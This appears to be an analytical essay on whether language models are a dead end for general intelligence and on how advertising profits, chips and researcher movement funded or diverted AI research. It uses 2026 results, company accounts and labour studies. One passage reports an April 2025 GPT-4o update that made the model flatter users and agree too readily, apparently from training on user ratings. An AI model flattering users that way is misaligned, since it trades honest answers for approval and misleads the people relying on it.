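The objection that these systems are statistical may also apply to much of human learning. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that many theories of learning are statistical in some sense, including those that start from explicit hypotheses and weigh them against evidence. It concludes that "statistical modelling", once derided, has turned out to be very powerful.

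### Reliability, novelty and a survey

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that current systems are statistical, and also that they fail on reliability and novelty. In one comparison, they cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before. The pigeons had a skill that worked on pictures of that sort, and nobody concluded that they had flexible intelligence.

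Another study asked people and language models to judge how reliable news sources were. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models tended to give a firm answer. In medical tests, models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, which suggests that they were relying on something other than the patient's details. They also became unstable after small changes to the cases.

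By early 2026, language models had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing Terence Tao, Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that these solutions came mainly from searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

Many researchers shared these doubts, at least in early 2025. The AAAI report surveyed 475 people, and according to Brookings, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. About two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, probably those most interested in AGI.

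The survey's wording also matters, because someone could doubt that scaling alone would be enough and still think that language models were most of the way to general intelligence. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic. Much of the progress since the survey has come from additions such as more reinforcement learning and tools, rather than from scaling up the text predictors of 2024. So the survey is decent evidence that most academics in early 2025 didn't expect scaling alone to be enough. It is much weaker evidence on whether the line of research that began with translation could lead to general intelligence.

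The Brookings article also cites people who think the problem is language itself. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2023 that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, think real progress will require data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment.

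### The results of late 2026

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of calculation. Lance Fortnow explains it in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Take a grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, both formulas have about 2.4 billion billion terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps. Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication.

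Anthropic's proof shows that for an n-by-n grid the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. Any fixed power of n, such as n^10, can be written as 2^(10 log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, no fixed power of n is ever enough. OpenAI's proof gives the slightly weaker exponent 5/4. Both companies also supplied versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

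One reply to the Erdős results, that the problems were obscure, doesn't apply here, because VP versus VNP was well known. Fortnow calls the proof the year's most important result in computational complexity. Was it recombination? Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that both proofs seem to use a highly nontrivial kind of compression and then finish with diagonalization (constructing something that differs from every item on a list), which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". 张 (2026) reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*) that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. So the proofs combine an old method with a new one, as much human mathematics does.

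OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture a month earlier. Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, roughly, that waves can come to an extremely sharp focus only briefly. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The AI proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central conjectures, Kakeya's and Stein's. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the proof's key step was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The model generated the proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed the next day.

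Such results come from models anyone can pay to use as well as from the companies' internal systems. Aaronson also describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that solves a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. The three write that the publicly available GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and that they mostly checked and simplified them.

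These systems now produce mathematical methods that experts didn't have. If that counts as novelty, the strong version of the dead-end claim is wrong about them. Larson's view that no amount of induction could lead to a good new hypothesis looks especially hard to maintain, unless he credits reinforcement learning alone. But automatic checking works best in mathematics, so reinforcement learning probably helps most there. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than the difficulty of the theorems suggests.

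Paid work is messier, and people have to judge the result. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of its previous leading model. A rise that fast is hard to explain if these systems only do well on familiar tests. Still, the model's work fell short on nearly six projects in ten, a failure rate few clients would accept from a freelancer.

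The evidence on reliability favors the critics, and a good part of it comes from Kelly and colleagues. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a group only if the model answers all four versions correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in a row. On that score the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

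Some fall is inevitable, since small error rates add up. A model that was right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. The leading models do much better than that, because they fail some questions repeatedly and others hardly ever. It is more troubling that when one of the twelve best models failed in a group of four versions, in most cases it failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who understood how to count steaming mugs would not normally lose the ability when the mugs moved. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which fits the view of Browning and LeCun that text leaves something out.

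The exam was deliberately hard for models, however, because its designers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, and removed those that too few people could answer. Even so, individual human testers got only 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' scores on the whole exam. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions and best on pictures, while models showed the opposite pattern. In one case, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask the same person the same question four times, or test people on all four versions, so nobody knows how a person would do on the stricter score.

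## What has advertising money paid for in general AI?

The systems that proved theorems in 2026 needed a vast amount of expensive computing. Even if a click predictor could never be developed into general intelligence, its profits could help the search for it by paying for chips and researchers for other AI projects. In 2007 Goertzel wished that Google would spend its money this way. How far Google and Meta have since done so can be estimated from their accounts.

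### Profits and data centres

Google's advertising brought in $294.7 billion in 2025, according to Alphabet, about six times the company's total revenue in 2012. Meta's brought in $196.2 billion the same year (Meta, 2026). Neither company publishes its profit from advertising alone. Alphabet reports a combined profit for Google Services, which also includes subscriptions, phones and the app store. Meta reports a profit for its "Family of Apps", which earns nearly all its revenue from ads.

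The table gives a rough estimate of advertising profit for the first half of 2026, assuming that every dollar of revenue within a division is equally profitable. It uses Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) and the results Meta published in July. Capital spending is spending on long-lasting assets, which at these companies are mostly servers and data centres.

| First half of 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
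| Advertising revenue | $158.9bn | $114.4bn |
| Operating profit of the division that sells the ads | $80.1bn | $50.3bn |
| Advertising's share of that division's revenue | 86% | 98% |
| Estimated advertising profit | $69.1bn | $49.5bn |
| Capital spending | $80.6bn | $50.9bn |
| Share of capital spending that this profit could cover | 86% | 97% |

The combined profit of $118.6 billion equals about 90% of the combined capital spending of $131.5 billion. The true profit from advertising is probably higher than this estimate, because advertising probably earns a better margin than phones do. But these profits are before tax. At Alphabet's tax rate of 19%, its profit would cover about 69% of its capital spending instead of 86%.

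Capital spending also covers more than general AI. The same data centres run Search, YouTube and the ad auction, and Google rents out a good part of them to cloud customers. A closer measure is the central category in Alphabet's accounts, separate from Google Services, which includes the cost of developing its general AI models along with philanthropy and some legal and finance costs. That category lost $11.2 billion in the half-year. If it includes all the work on general models, advertising profit could have paid for that work six times over. Critics can use this figure too, since it suggests that Google could have afforded a much larger effort from advertising alone.

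Until recently, advertising profit could cover all capital spending at Meta and Alphabet. Meta's estimated advertising profit in 2025 was 1.4 times its capital spending. By the third quarter of 2026, advertising profit no longer covered capital spending at either company. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion that quarter, while Google Services made $39.2 billion. If 86% of that came from ads, as in the first half of the year, advertising could cover about two-thirds of the spending.

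Meta's quarter is harder to interpret because of a legal settlement. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), the company spent $34.9 billion on capital projects and made an operating profit of $13.0 billion, after a $9.9 billion charge to settle lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health. If its virtual-reality division lost $4.6 billion, as it did in the previous quarter, the apps made about $27.5 billion before the settlement, enough to cover 79% of the capital spending. Counting the settlement as a cost of the business, which seems fair given what the lawsuits were about, lowers that figure to about half.

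Investors now supply much of the rest. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of new notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter. Google Cloud also contributes more, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion, about three times that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's commitments to buy chips, servers, electricity and video rights at $924.4 billion, more than three years of Google's 2025 advertising revenue. Lenders presumably trust these commitments more because Alphabet's search engine is very profitable, so advertising also supports some of the borrowing.

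### DeepMind's losses

The sums were much smaller when Google bought DeepMind, a young London company with no product to sell, in January 2014. Press reports put the price at about £400 million. Until then, investors such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk had funded DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, has said that he sold partly because he wanted to spend his time on research rather than raising money.

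British companies have to file accounts, so DeepMind's results for the next few years are public. It lost about £300 million in 2017, £470 million in 2018 (the loss that prompted Marcus's essay in *Wired*) and £477 million in 2019. The 2019 loss was more than the reported purchase price of the whole company. That year another part of Alphabet also waived a £1.1 billion debt that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind reported a small profit for 2020, but its customers were other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended mostly on how much Alphabet chose to pay for DeepMind's work.

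DeepMind lost roughly $1.6 billion over the three years, enough to bankrupt almost any start-up. Google's advertising revenue over the same period was about $346 billion, so DeepMind cost Google less than 50 cents for every $100 of ads sold.

With this money, Google funded AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and much of the reinforcement learning research that language models now depend on. DeepMind researchers also showed in 2022 that developers had been making their language models too large for the amount of training text, which changed how most laboratories use their computing power.

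If Google had not paid for DeepMind, another advertising company might have, since Facebook reportedly tried to buy it too. OpenAI's early history shows that donors were also willing to support general AI research, but with far less money than Google could easily afford. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with $1 billion in pledges, but by its own later account it received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. DeepMind lost as much as those donations combined in under three months of 2019.

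OpenAI might not have existed if Google hadn't bought DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Google's advertising money therefore paid for DeepMind, a leading laboratory, and gave OpenAI's founders a reason to start another.

### A chip for voice search

Google developed its AI chips because it was worried about how much electricity and floor space its data centres would need. In 2013, its engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, running a new speech recognition neural network would require Google to double the computing in its data centres. Google designed a cheaper chip for the purpose, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and had it running in data centres in 2015.

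A 2017 paper by Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google explains how the chip saves work. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a running total. An ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy moving numbers to and from memory between these steps. The TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 small multipliers, each of which holds one weight. Inputs flow across the grid from one side, and each multiplier adds its result to a total and passes it to the multiplier below, so the totals don't go back to memory until they are finished. At 700 million steps a second, the grid can perform

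256 × 256 × 700,000,000 ≈ 46 trillion

multiplications a second, with an addition for each. On Google's own workloads, the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the ordinary processors and graphics chips of the time.

Jouppi and colleagues also reported how the TPUs were being used in July 2016. Simple layered networks, such as RankBrain, which helped to order search results, accounted for 61% of the work. Networks for sequences, such as the one behind Google Translate, accounted for another 29%. Image-type networks, including AlphaGo, made up only 5%. Google had built the chip for voice search and used it mostly for ranking and translation, and DeepMind could then use some of the chips to play Go.

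The first TPU could only run networks already trained elsewhere. The second, in 2017, could also train them, and later versions trained BERT and Gemini. TPUs no longer depend on advertising for funding. Anthropic, a competitor, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them, and Google now also sells complete TPU systems to customers. Rijo cites Alphabet's statement that sales of these systems contributed meaningfully to its growth in the third quarter of 2026.

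Click prediction did affect the design of Google's TPUs. The big lookup tables in recommendation models suit the chip's grid of multipliers badly, because they require fetching scattered rows from memory rather than multiplying. Google therefore added special units for these tables. In a 2023 paper on the fourth-generation TPU, Jouppi and colleagues reported that the units made such models five to seven times faster and took up about 5% of the chip. This is one of the few measured examples of advertising taking resources from general AI, and the amount is small.

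Advertising money also paid for software used to train neural networks. Google's first system for training large networks across many machines was DistBelief, which its teams used for Search, advertising, speech recognition and Translate, among other products. Google released its successor, TensorFlow, for free in 2015. About a year later, Facebook's AI researchers released PyTorch, which was also free and built on an older academic program called Torch. OpenAI, which had no advertisements at the time, adopted PyTorch as its standard in 2020, the year of GPT-3. Without advertising money, someone would probably still have written a good free alternative, since academics had already produced Torch and a similar program, Theano, but those projects had far fewer paid engineers.

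### The processors Meta bought for Reels

In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the clearest case of equipment moving from recommendation to general AI. Patel asked how Zuckerberg had known to buy so many of Nvidia's H100 processors in 2022, before ChatGPT, when investors were selling Meta's shares because of its spending.

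Zuckerberg said that Meta had been behind. Facebook and Instagram used to choose mainly from the thousands of posts by people and pages a user followed. Reels, Meta's competitor to TikTok, recommends short videos by strangers, from hundreds of millions of candidates. Training models for that took many more graphics processors than Meta had, so it couldn't catch up with TikTok as fast as Zuckerberg wanted. He decided never to let that happen again, so he ordered enough processors for Reels and the feeds, then doubled the order in case another need arose. At the time, he expected that need would probably also involve content. Meta later used part of this capacity to train Llama 3, its 2024 language model.

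Zuckerberg has an interest in making old spending look far-sighted, but this account is easier to believe because he claims little foresight in it. Meta needed the first half of the order for recommendation. The business did not strictly need the second half, but Meta could buy it because advertising had made the company rich enough to keep spare processors.

In early 2024 Meta described two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each for training its largest language models. Together they would be about 14% of the 350,000 H100s it planned to own by the end of the year. Zuckerberg told Patel that a lot of the rest trained the models for Reels and the feeds, or served results to users. This roughly agrees with figures Facebook's engineers published around 2020, when recommendation models took more than half of the company's computing for AI training and about 80% of its computing for running trained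 models.

At Google, by contrast, recommendation-type models took about a quarter of the training work on its newest chips in October 2022, and transformers took more than half, according to the 2023 TPU paper. But nearly half of the transformer work was on BERT-type models, which Google uses in Search as well as in research. That leaves perhaps a third of the total training work for general-purpose language models.

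These shares are all old and have surely shifted towards language models since, but neither company publishes a current split. In January 2026, Meta attributed the coming growth in its capital spending to both Meta Superintelligence Labs and its core business, without dividing the total. If ranking and recommendation took between a quarter and a half of the two companies' $131.5 billion in the first half of 2026, about $66 billion to $99 billion would be left for everything else. Some of that would serve cloud customers rather than either company's own research, but even the lower figure is many times what anybody was spending on general AI when Marcus asked for a CERN for AI.

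Money and processors didn't make Meta a leader. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in 2025, and Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work soon afterwards. Meta didn't launch what Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model", Muse Wonder, until the third quarter of 2026. By then Anthropic, which has never sold advertising, had been making leading models for years.

### What advertising didn't pay for

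Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic funded its growth with advertising revenue of its own. When donations proved too small, OpenAI set up a company that could take investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly committed another $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft sells ads on Bing, but it makes most of its money from software and cloud computing. OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT in February 2023. By the end of 2025, before it had shown any ads, its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year, mostly from subscriptions and from businesses paying to use its models.

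A little advertising money reached Anthropic too, through Google, which had invested about $3 billion by early 2025 and owned some 14% of the company. Advertising was not Anthropic's main source of money, though. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026, mostly from businesses. There is no sign that Anthropic would have failed to find another investor in Google's place.

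This is serious evidence against the idea that general AI needed advertising. But nearly all of the investment arrived after 2019, and most of it after ChatGPT had shown that people would pay for such a system. Those who funded DeepMind in 2015, or the translation research that led to the transformer, had no working product to look at and could not expect one soon. Advertising money seems to have mattered most in those years, when the sums were small and few others offered them.

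Nvidia designed its graphics processors for video games, not advertising. Games need the same calculations done for each of the millions of dots on a screen. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use the chips for other calculations. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network on two gaming cards for less than a week and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The result persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks. Google then bought the tiny company that Krizhevsky had formed with his supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and a fellow student, Ilya Sutskever.

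Nvidia earned more from games than from data centres until the start of 2022, so people who bought graphics cards for games arguably did as much as advertisers to pay for the hardware behind GPT-3. Advertising companies became important customers later. Their orders helped to pay for larger and faster chips, but also reduced the limited supply available to AI laboratories, as when Meta bought processors for Reels in 2022.

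### Advertisements in ChatGPT

In May 2024, Altman told an audience at Harvard that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of advertising as a last resort. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads, and began showing them in the United States on February 9. Labeled ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. This means that OpenAI, which was founded to build general intelligence, now also has to predict clicks. At launch, it chose ads by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, and could also use a person's past chats and earlier responses to ads.

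OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on August 31 that annualised ad revenue had reached $1 billion in under 200 days. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief said in early December that annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

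An annualised figure scales a short period up to a full year, and the days around Cyber Monday are about the best an advertising business could pick. Advertisers' enthusiasm may not last either. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that just before the August announcement, advertising agencies had been complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing. Even taken at face value, $3 billion equals what Google's ads earned every three and a half days in the second quarter of 2026, and would pay for between five and six days of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter.

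The $3 billion a year is also small per person, at less than $3 for each of OpenAI's more than one billion weekly users. Meta earned about $17 from advertising per daily user in the third quarter alone. Daily and weekly users aren't directly comparable, and many ChatGPT users don't yet see ads, but a gap that wide gives OpenAI a reason to show more ads.

OpenAI promised at the start that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see people's conversations, and that it would not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

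OpenAI's competitors distanced themselves from its move into advertising. Anthropic announced in February that Claude would stay free of ads, and it ran Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbots that slip sales pitches into personal advice. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had promised not to do that. Hassabis said in January that he was surprised OpenAI had moved to ads so early and that Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Both rivals stood to gain from these statements, and Google was unlikely to object to advertising in principle because its own business depends on it.

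Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI as the ads began and explained why in the *New York Times*. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that a growing ad business would create strong pressure to loosen them, as had happened at Facebook. Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive and has to be paid for somehow, and didn't think ads were wrong in themselves. The essay's alternatives included having businesses subsidise free users and giving an independent body real power over how the company uses conversations.

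### Research or engagement?

OpenAI describes the ads as support for its free service. If answering a typical free user's questions costs more than $3 a year, the ads don't cover even that, and none of the ad money goes directly to research into general AI. Research can still benefit, because each dollar from ads is one that OpenAI doesn't have to get from subscribers or investors to run the free service. The free service also attracts future subscribers and supplies conversations that OpenAI can learn from.

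Advertising's effect on a company's priorities depends on how much the company gains or loses from each extra question. Suppose an answer costs 0.3 cents to produce. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so each extra question loses OpenAI 0.3 cents. If a free user sees an ad with one answer in ten, and each ad earns 6 cents, ads bring in an average of 0.6 cents per answer, and each extra question makes an average profit of 0.3 cents. These numbers are invented, but whenever ads earn more per answer than the answer costs, a company gains by keeping people talking, even if they have nothing left to ask.

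Advertising would strengthen this temptation, but it exists with subscriptions too, because people who hardly use a service cancel it. In April 2025, well before the ads, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company later said it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably contributed.

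In the one public case that shows how OpenAI ranks advertising against model development, the model came first. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new Gemini model, Altman reportedly told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay other projects, including advertising. This shows that ads compete with model development for people's time inside the company. But the ads had no revenue to lose yet, and a business earning billions would be harder to put off.

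Outsiders could get better evidence on the promise about answers by asking the same questions from two randomly chosen sets of accounts, one with ads and one without, and counting how often ChatGPT recommends a company that advertises. If it did so in 20% of answers without ads and 22% with them, the test would need about 6,500 answers in each group, an affordable number, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. But the test would miss any change that OpenAI made to the model for everybody, so the testers would also have to track how often ChatGPT names advertisers over time and compare them with similar companies that don't advertise.

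The promise about time spent is harder for outsiders to check, because people will also spend longer with a more useful model. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing which measurements it uses to decide whether to release a new version, and what it does when a version raises the number of messages but people rate the answers no better. The split of staff and computing between advertising and research would show whether the ads are paying for general AI or taking resources from it. OpenAI hasn't published that split, and neither have Google or Meta, which have sold ads for more than twenty years.

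## Has commercial success drawn researchers away from other routes to general intelligence?

The claim that commercial AI diverts resources from general intelligence is more plausible for people than for money, because a company can borrow when its profits run short, but an engineer who spends the year on click prediction can't spend it on anything else. The best-known version of the claim comes from Jeff Hammerbacher, who joined Facebook in 2006 and built a team to analyse what its users did. Facebook used the results to target ads, and Hammerbacher left after two years. In BusinessWeek's *This Tech Bubble Is Different* (2011), he complained that "the best minds of my generation" were working out how to make people click on ads.

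Hammerbacher wanted companies like Facebook to use their computers on unsolved problems in science; he wasn't talking about general intelligence. It isn't obvious that the people at these companies would have chosen those problems on their own. Hammerbacher himself came to Facebook from the investment bank Bear Stearns, where he did mathematical work for traders, and he might well have kept doing that otherwise. His two years at Facebook gave him experience he could offer scientists. Afterwards he co-founded Cloudera, which adapted the web companies' data tools for other uses, such as finding a gene that a group of cancer patients share.

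*The best minds of my generation*, an undated blog post, replies that Hammerbacher might as well have said that an aircraft carrier exists to keep its flag afloat. On this view, predicting clicks is one of many uses for warehouse-sized computers, storage systems and machine learning. That is right about much of the equipment, as Google's chips show, but less convincing about people whose work has no other use. For example, an engineer who spends a year correcting the predicted value of a "like" has mostly helped one company's auction, while one who makes storage cheaper helps anyone with data to store.

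Some researchers have worked on both advertising and more general AI. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, had earlier helped build the system Google used to match ads to web pages. He might have got to the transformer sooner if he hadn't spent years on ads, but Google might never have been able to employ him without its ad business. We need data on many researchers to draw conclusions that go beyond individual careers.

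### Where the researchers went

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracks 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by linking their published papers to American employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

Pay probably explains a good deal of this. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to only $392,000. The gap grew from about $300,000 to $1.5 million.

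Moving to industry also changed what people produced. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry with people of the same age and field who moved from one university to another in the same year. They used this comparison because people who leave a university may already have lost interest in writing papers, which could make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Three years later, those who had gone to industry were writing 64% fewer papers than the comparison would predict and obtaining 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large partly because few academics patent anything. The chance of obtaining a patent in a given year rose by 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing a paper fell by 30 points.

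Much of the work these people did in industry, then, presumably appeared in neither papers nor patents. Some of it went into products, and some stayed secret. If a secret method would have helped researchers elsewhere build general intelligence, the field lost something even though the method's inventor was still working on AI.

The 68% doesn't measure how many people moved into advertising, because the study counts any employer that isn't a college or university as "industry", including hospitals, banks and laboratories like DeepMind. Most younger researchers who left joined either information companies or technical services firms, a category that covers much of the computer industry. The published figures don't separate chip designers from people who tune ad auctions.

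The timing doesn't point to advertising either. Google and Facebook were already hiring for their ad businesses in the 2000s, but top pay rose sharply only in the 2010s, as neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. After the transformer paper of 2017, the share of young academic AI researchers who left each year for large, old firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. Companies seem to have been competing for people who could build neural networks. Some of those networks were for ads and recommendations, but nobody knows how many.

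The number of AI researchers in universities can rise even as their share of the field falls. Akcigit and colleagues found about 7,500 AI researchers in industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. If industry's share averaged 53% in the first period and 63% in the second, which roughly fits the yearly figures, the number in universities rose from about 6,700 to about 10,600.

According to Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, a repost of a 2023 *Financial Times* article, Nur Ahmed of MIT said that many academic researchers had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete with companies. Ahmed and two colleagues had just published a study in *Science*, which found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

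This is good evidence that companies had come to dominate one kind of research. It is much weaker evidence that other kinds suffered, because Ahmed's main example of something academics could no longer build was a large language model. A professor who can't afford to build a rival to GPT-4 might take up a neglected approach instead, which would make the field more varied, or might spend the next five years testing GPT-4, and Ahmed's remark is consistent with either.

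### A narrower field or a larger one?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of AI research directly. They used software to sort AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into more than 550 topics by the words in their abstracts. Then they measured how evenly the papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were from each other. On most of their measures, variety rose sharply after 2012, as researchers found new uses for neural networks, and stopped rising in about 2017.

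Papers with at least one author from a company covered a narrower range of topics than the rest. Companies were over-represented in work on language, images, graphics chips and recommendations, and on a topic that the software labelled "conversion revenue ads click advertising". Universities did relatively more work on medicine, law and ethics. Papers with a company author were cited about twice as often as others, and were still cited more after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and year. A fairly small group of company researchers may therefore have influenced what other researchers worked on.

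The evidence that companies themselves are narrower is weaker than the summary suggests. Klinger and colleagues made 18 estimates of the difference between individual companies and other institutions, allowing for how many papers each organisation had published. Only five were statistically significant, though all five showed companies to be narrower. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations. These universities work closely with companies, which may have influenced them, but they may also have chosen the same promising topics independently. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and say that it doesn't establish causation.

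Researchers can also study many topics without pursuing many routes to general intelligence. Papers on reading hospital scans make the field more varied, but few people would call them a separate route to AGI. Companies specialised in reinforcement learning, which later became very important for language models, while academic specialities included swarm optimisation, a family of search methods inspired by bees and flocks of birds. To judge whether the field gave up on a promising idea, we have to identify the idea, which counting topics can't do.

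A measure of how evenly papers are spread across approaches can fall even while every approach gains researchers. If a field grows from 10,000 researchers to 100,000 and the share working on unfashionable methods falls from 20% to 4%, the number working on those methods still doubles, from 2,000 to 4,000. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may underestimate the range of ideas in a growing field for this reason.

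None of these studies includes a count of the people who worked on advertising or evidence of what they would otherwise have done. Knowing their employers wouldn't be enough, since Google employed both the people who tuned its ad auction and the people who invented the transformer. A better test would be to see where advertising engineers went after losing jobs they hadn't chosen to leave. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, and some of those people must have worked on ads. If most of them went to banks and retailers, advertising had probably not been keeping many people from AGI research. The claim that it had would look much stronger if a quarter of them went to AI laboratories, although AI companies' eager hiring after ChatGPT would exaggerate the effect.

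### "The oxygen out of the room"

Language models, like advertising, might have drawn researchers away from every other approach to general intelligence once they began to make money. François Chollet, who built the ARC-AGI puzzles and worked at Google, made this charge on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years" and gave two reasons.

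One was secrecy. Four years earlier, he said, laboratories had published all their best results, and OpenAI had single-handedly ended this. Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur who was launching a prize for the puzzles with Chollet, pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 contained no technical detail and that Google's paper on Gemini was no better. Knoop thought secrecy was a bad bet, because open sharing had led to the transformer.

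Chollet's other reason was that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He said everyone was now working on variations of them, though he thought they led away from AGI. He recalled that progress was faster in 2015 and 2016, when a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

Others took Chollet to be blaming commerce, though he didn't do so explicitly. *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024), a blog post from the same month, said the charge was that OpenAI had switched into "full-business mode", which required secrecy and too much commitment to language models.

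Klinger and colleagues describe economic models in which people rationally crowd into one approach even though a better one is available. Suppose one method will reliably produce a better product next year, while another might produce something far better in fifteen years, but competitors could copy it by then. Each company does best by choosing the first method, even if all of them would eventually gain from somebody choosing the second. The popular method then gets easier to use, because chip designers and programmers build for it. Voss and Jovanović's "Narrow AI Trap" is much the same problem inside a single team.

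The mechanism is believable, but the size of the effect is less certain. OpenAI's o1 is a good test case for the effect of secrecy. OpenAI released the model, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek published a method that produced similar results in January 2025, about four months later. DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that such a model was possible, and this comparison can't include methods that nobody outside has rediscovered. Still, if the most important technique of 2024 stayed secret for only four months, a five-year delay would require many such secrets.

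The memory of 2015 is partly right, because it matches the period when Klinger and colleagues found variety growing fastest. But variety stopped growing in about 2017, three years before GPT-3 and five before ChatGPT, so OpenAI's success with language models can't have been the cause. The "thousand times" must be a figure of speech. Akcigit and colleagues found about 18,000 AI researchers in American industry in 2011–2021, and a thousand times even half that number would be 9 million people.

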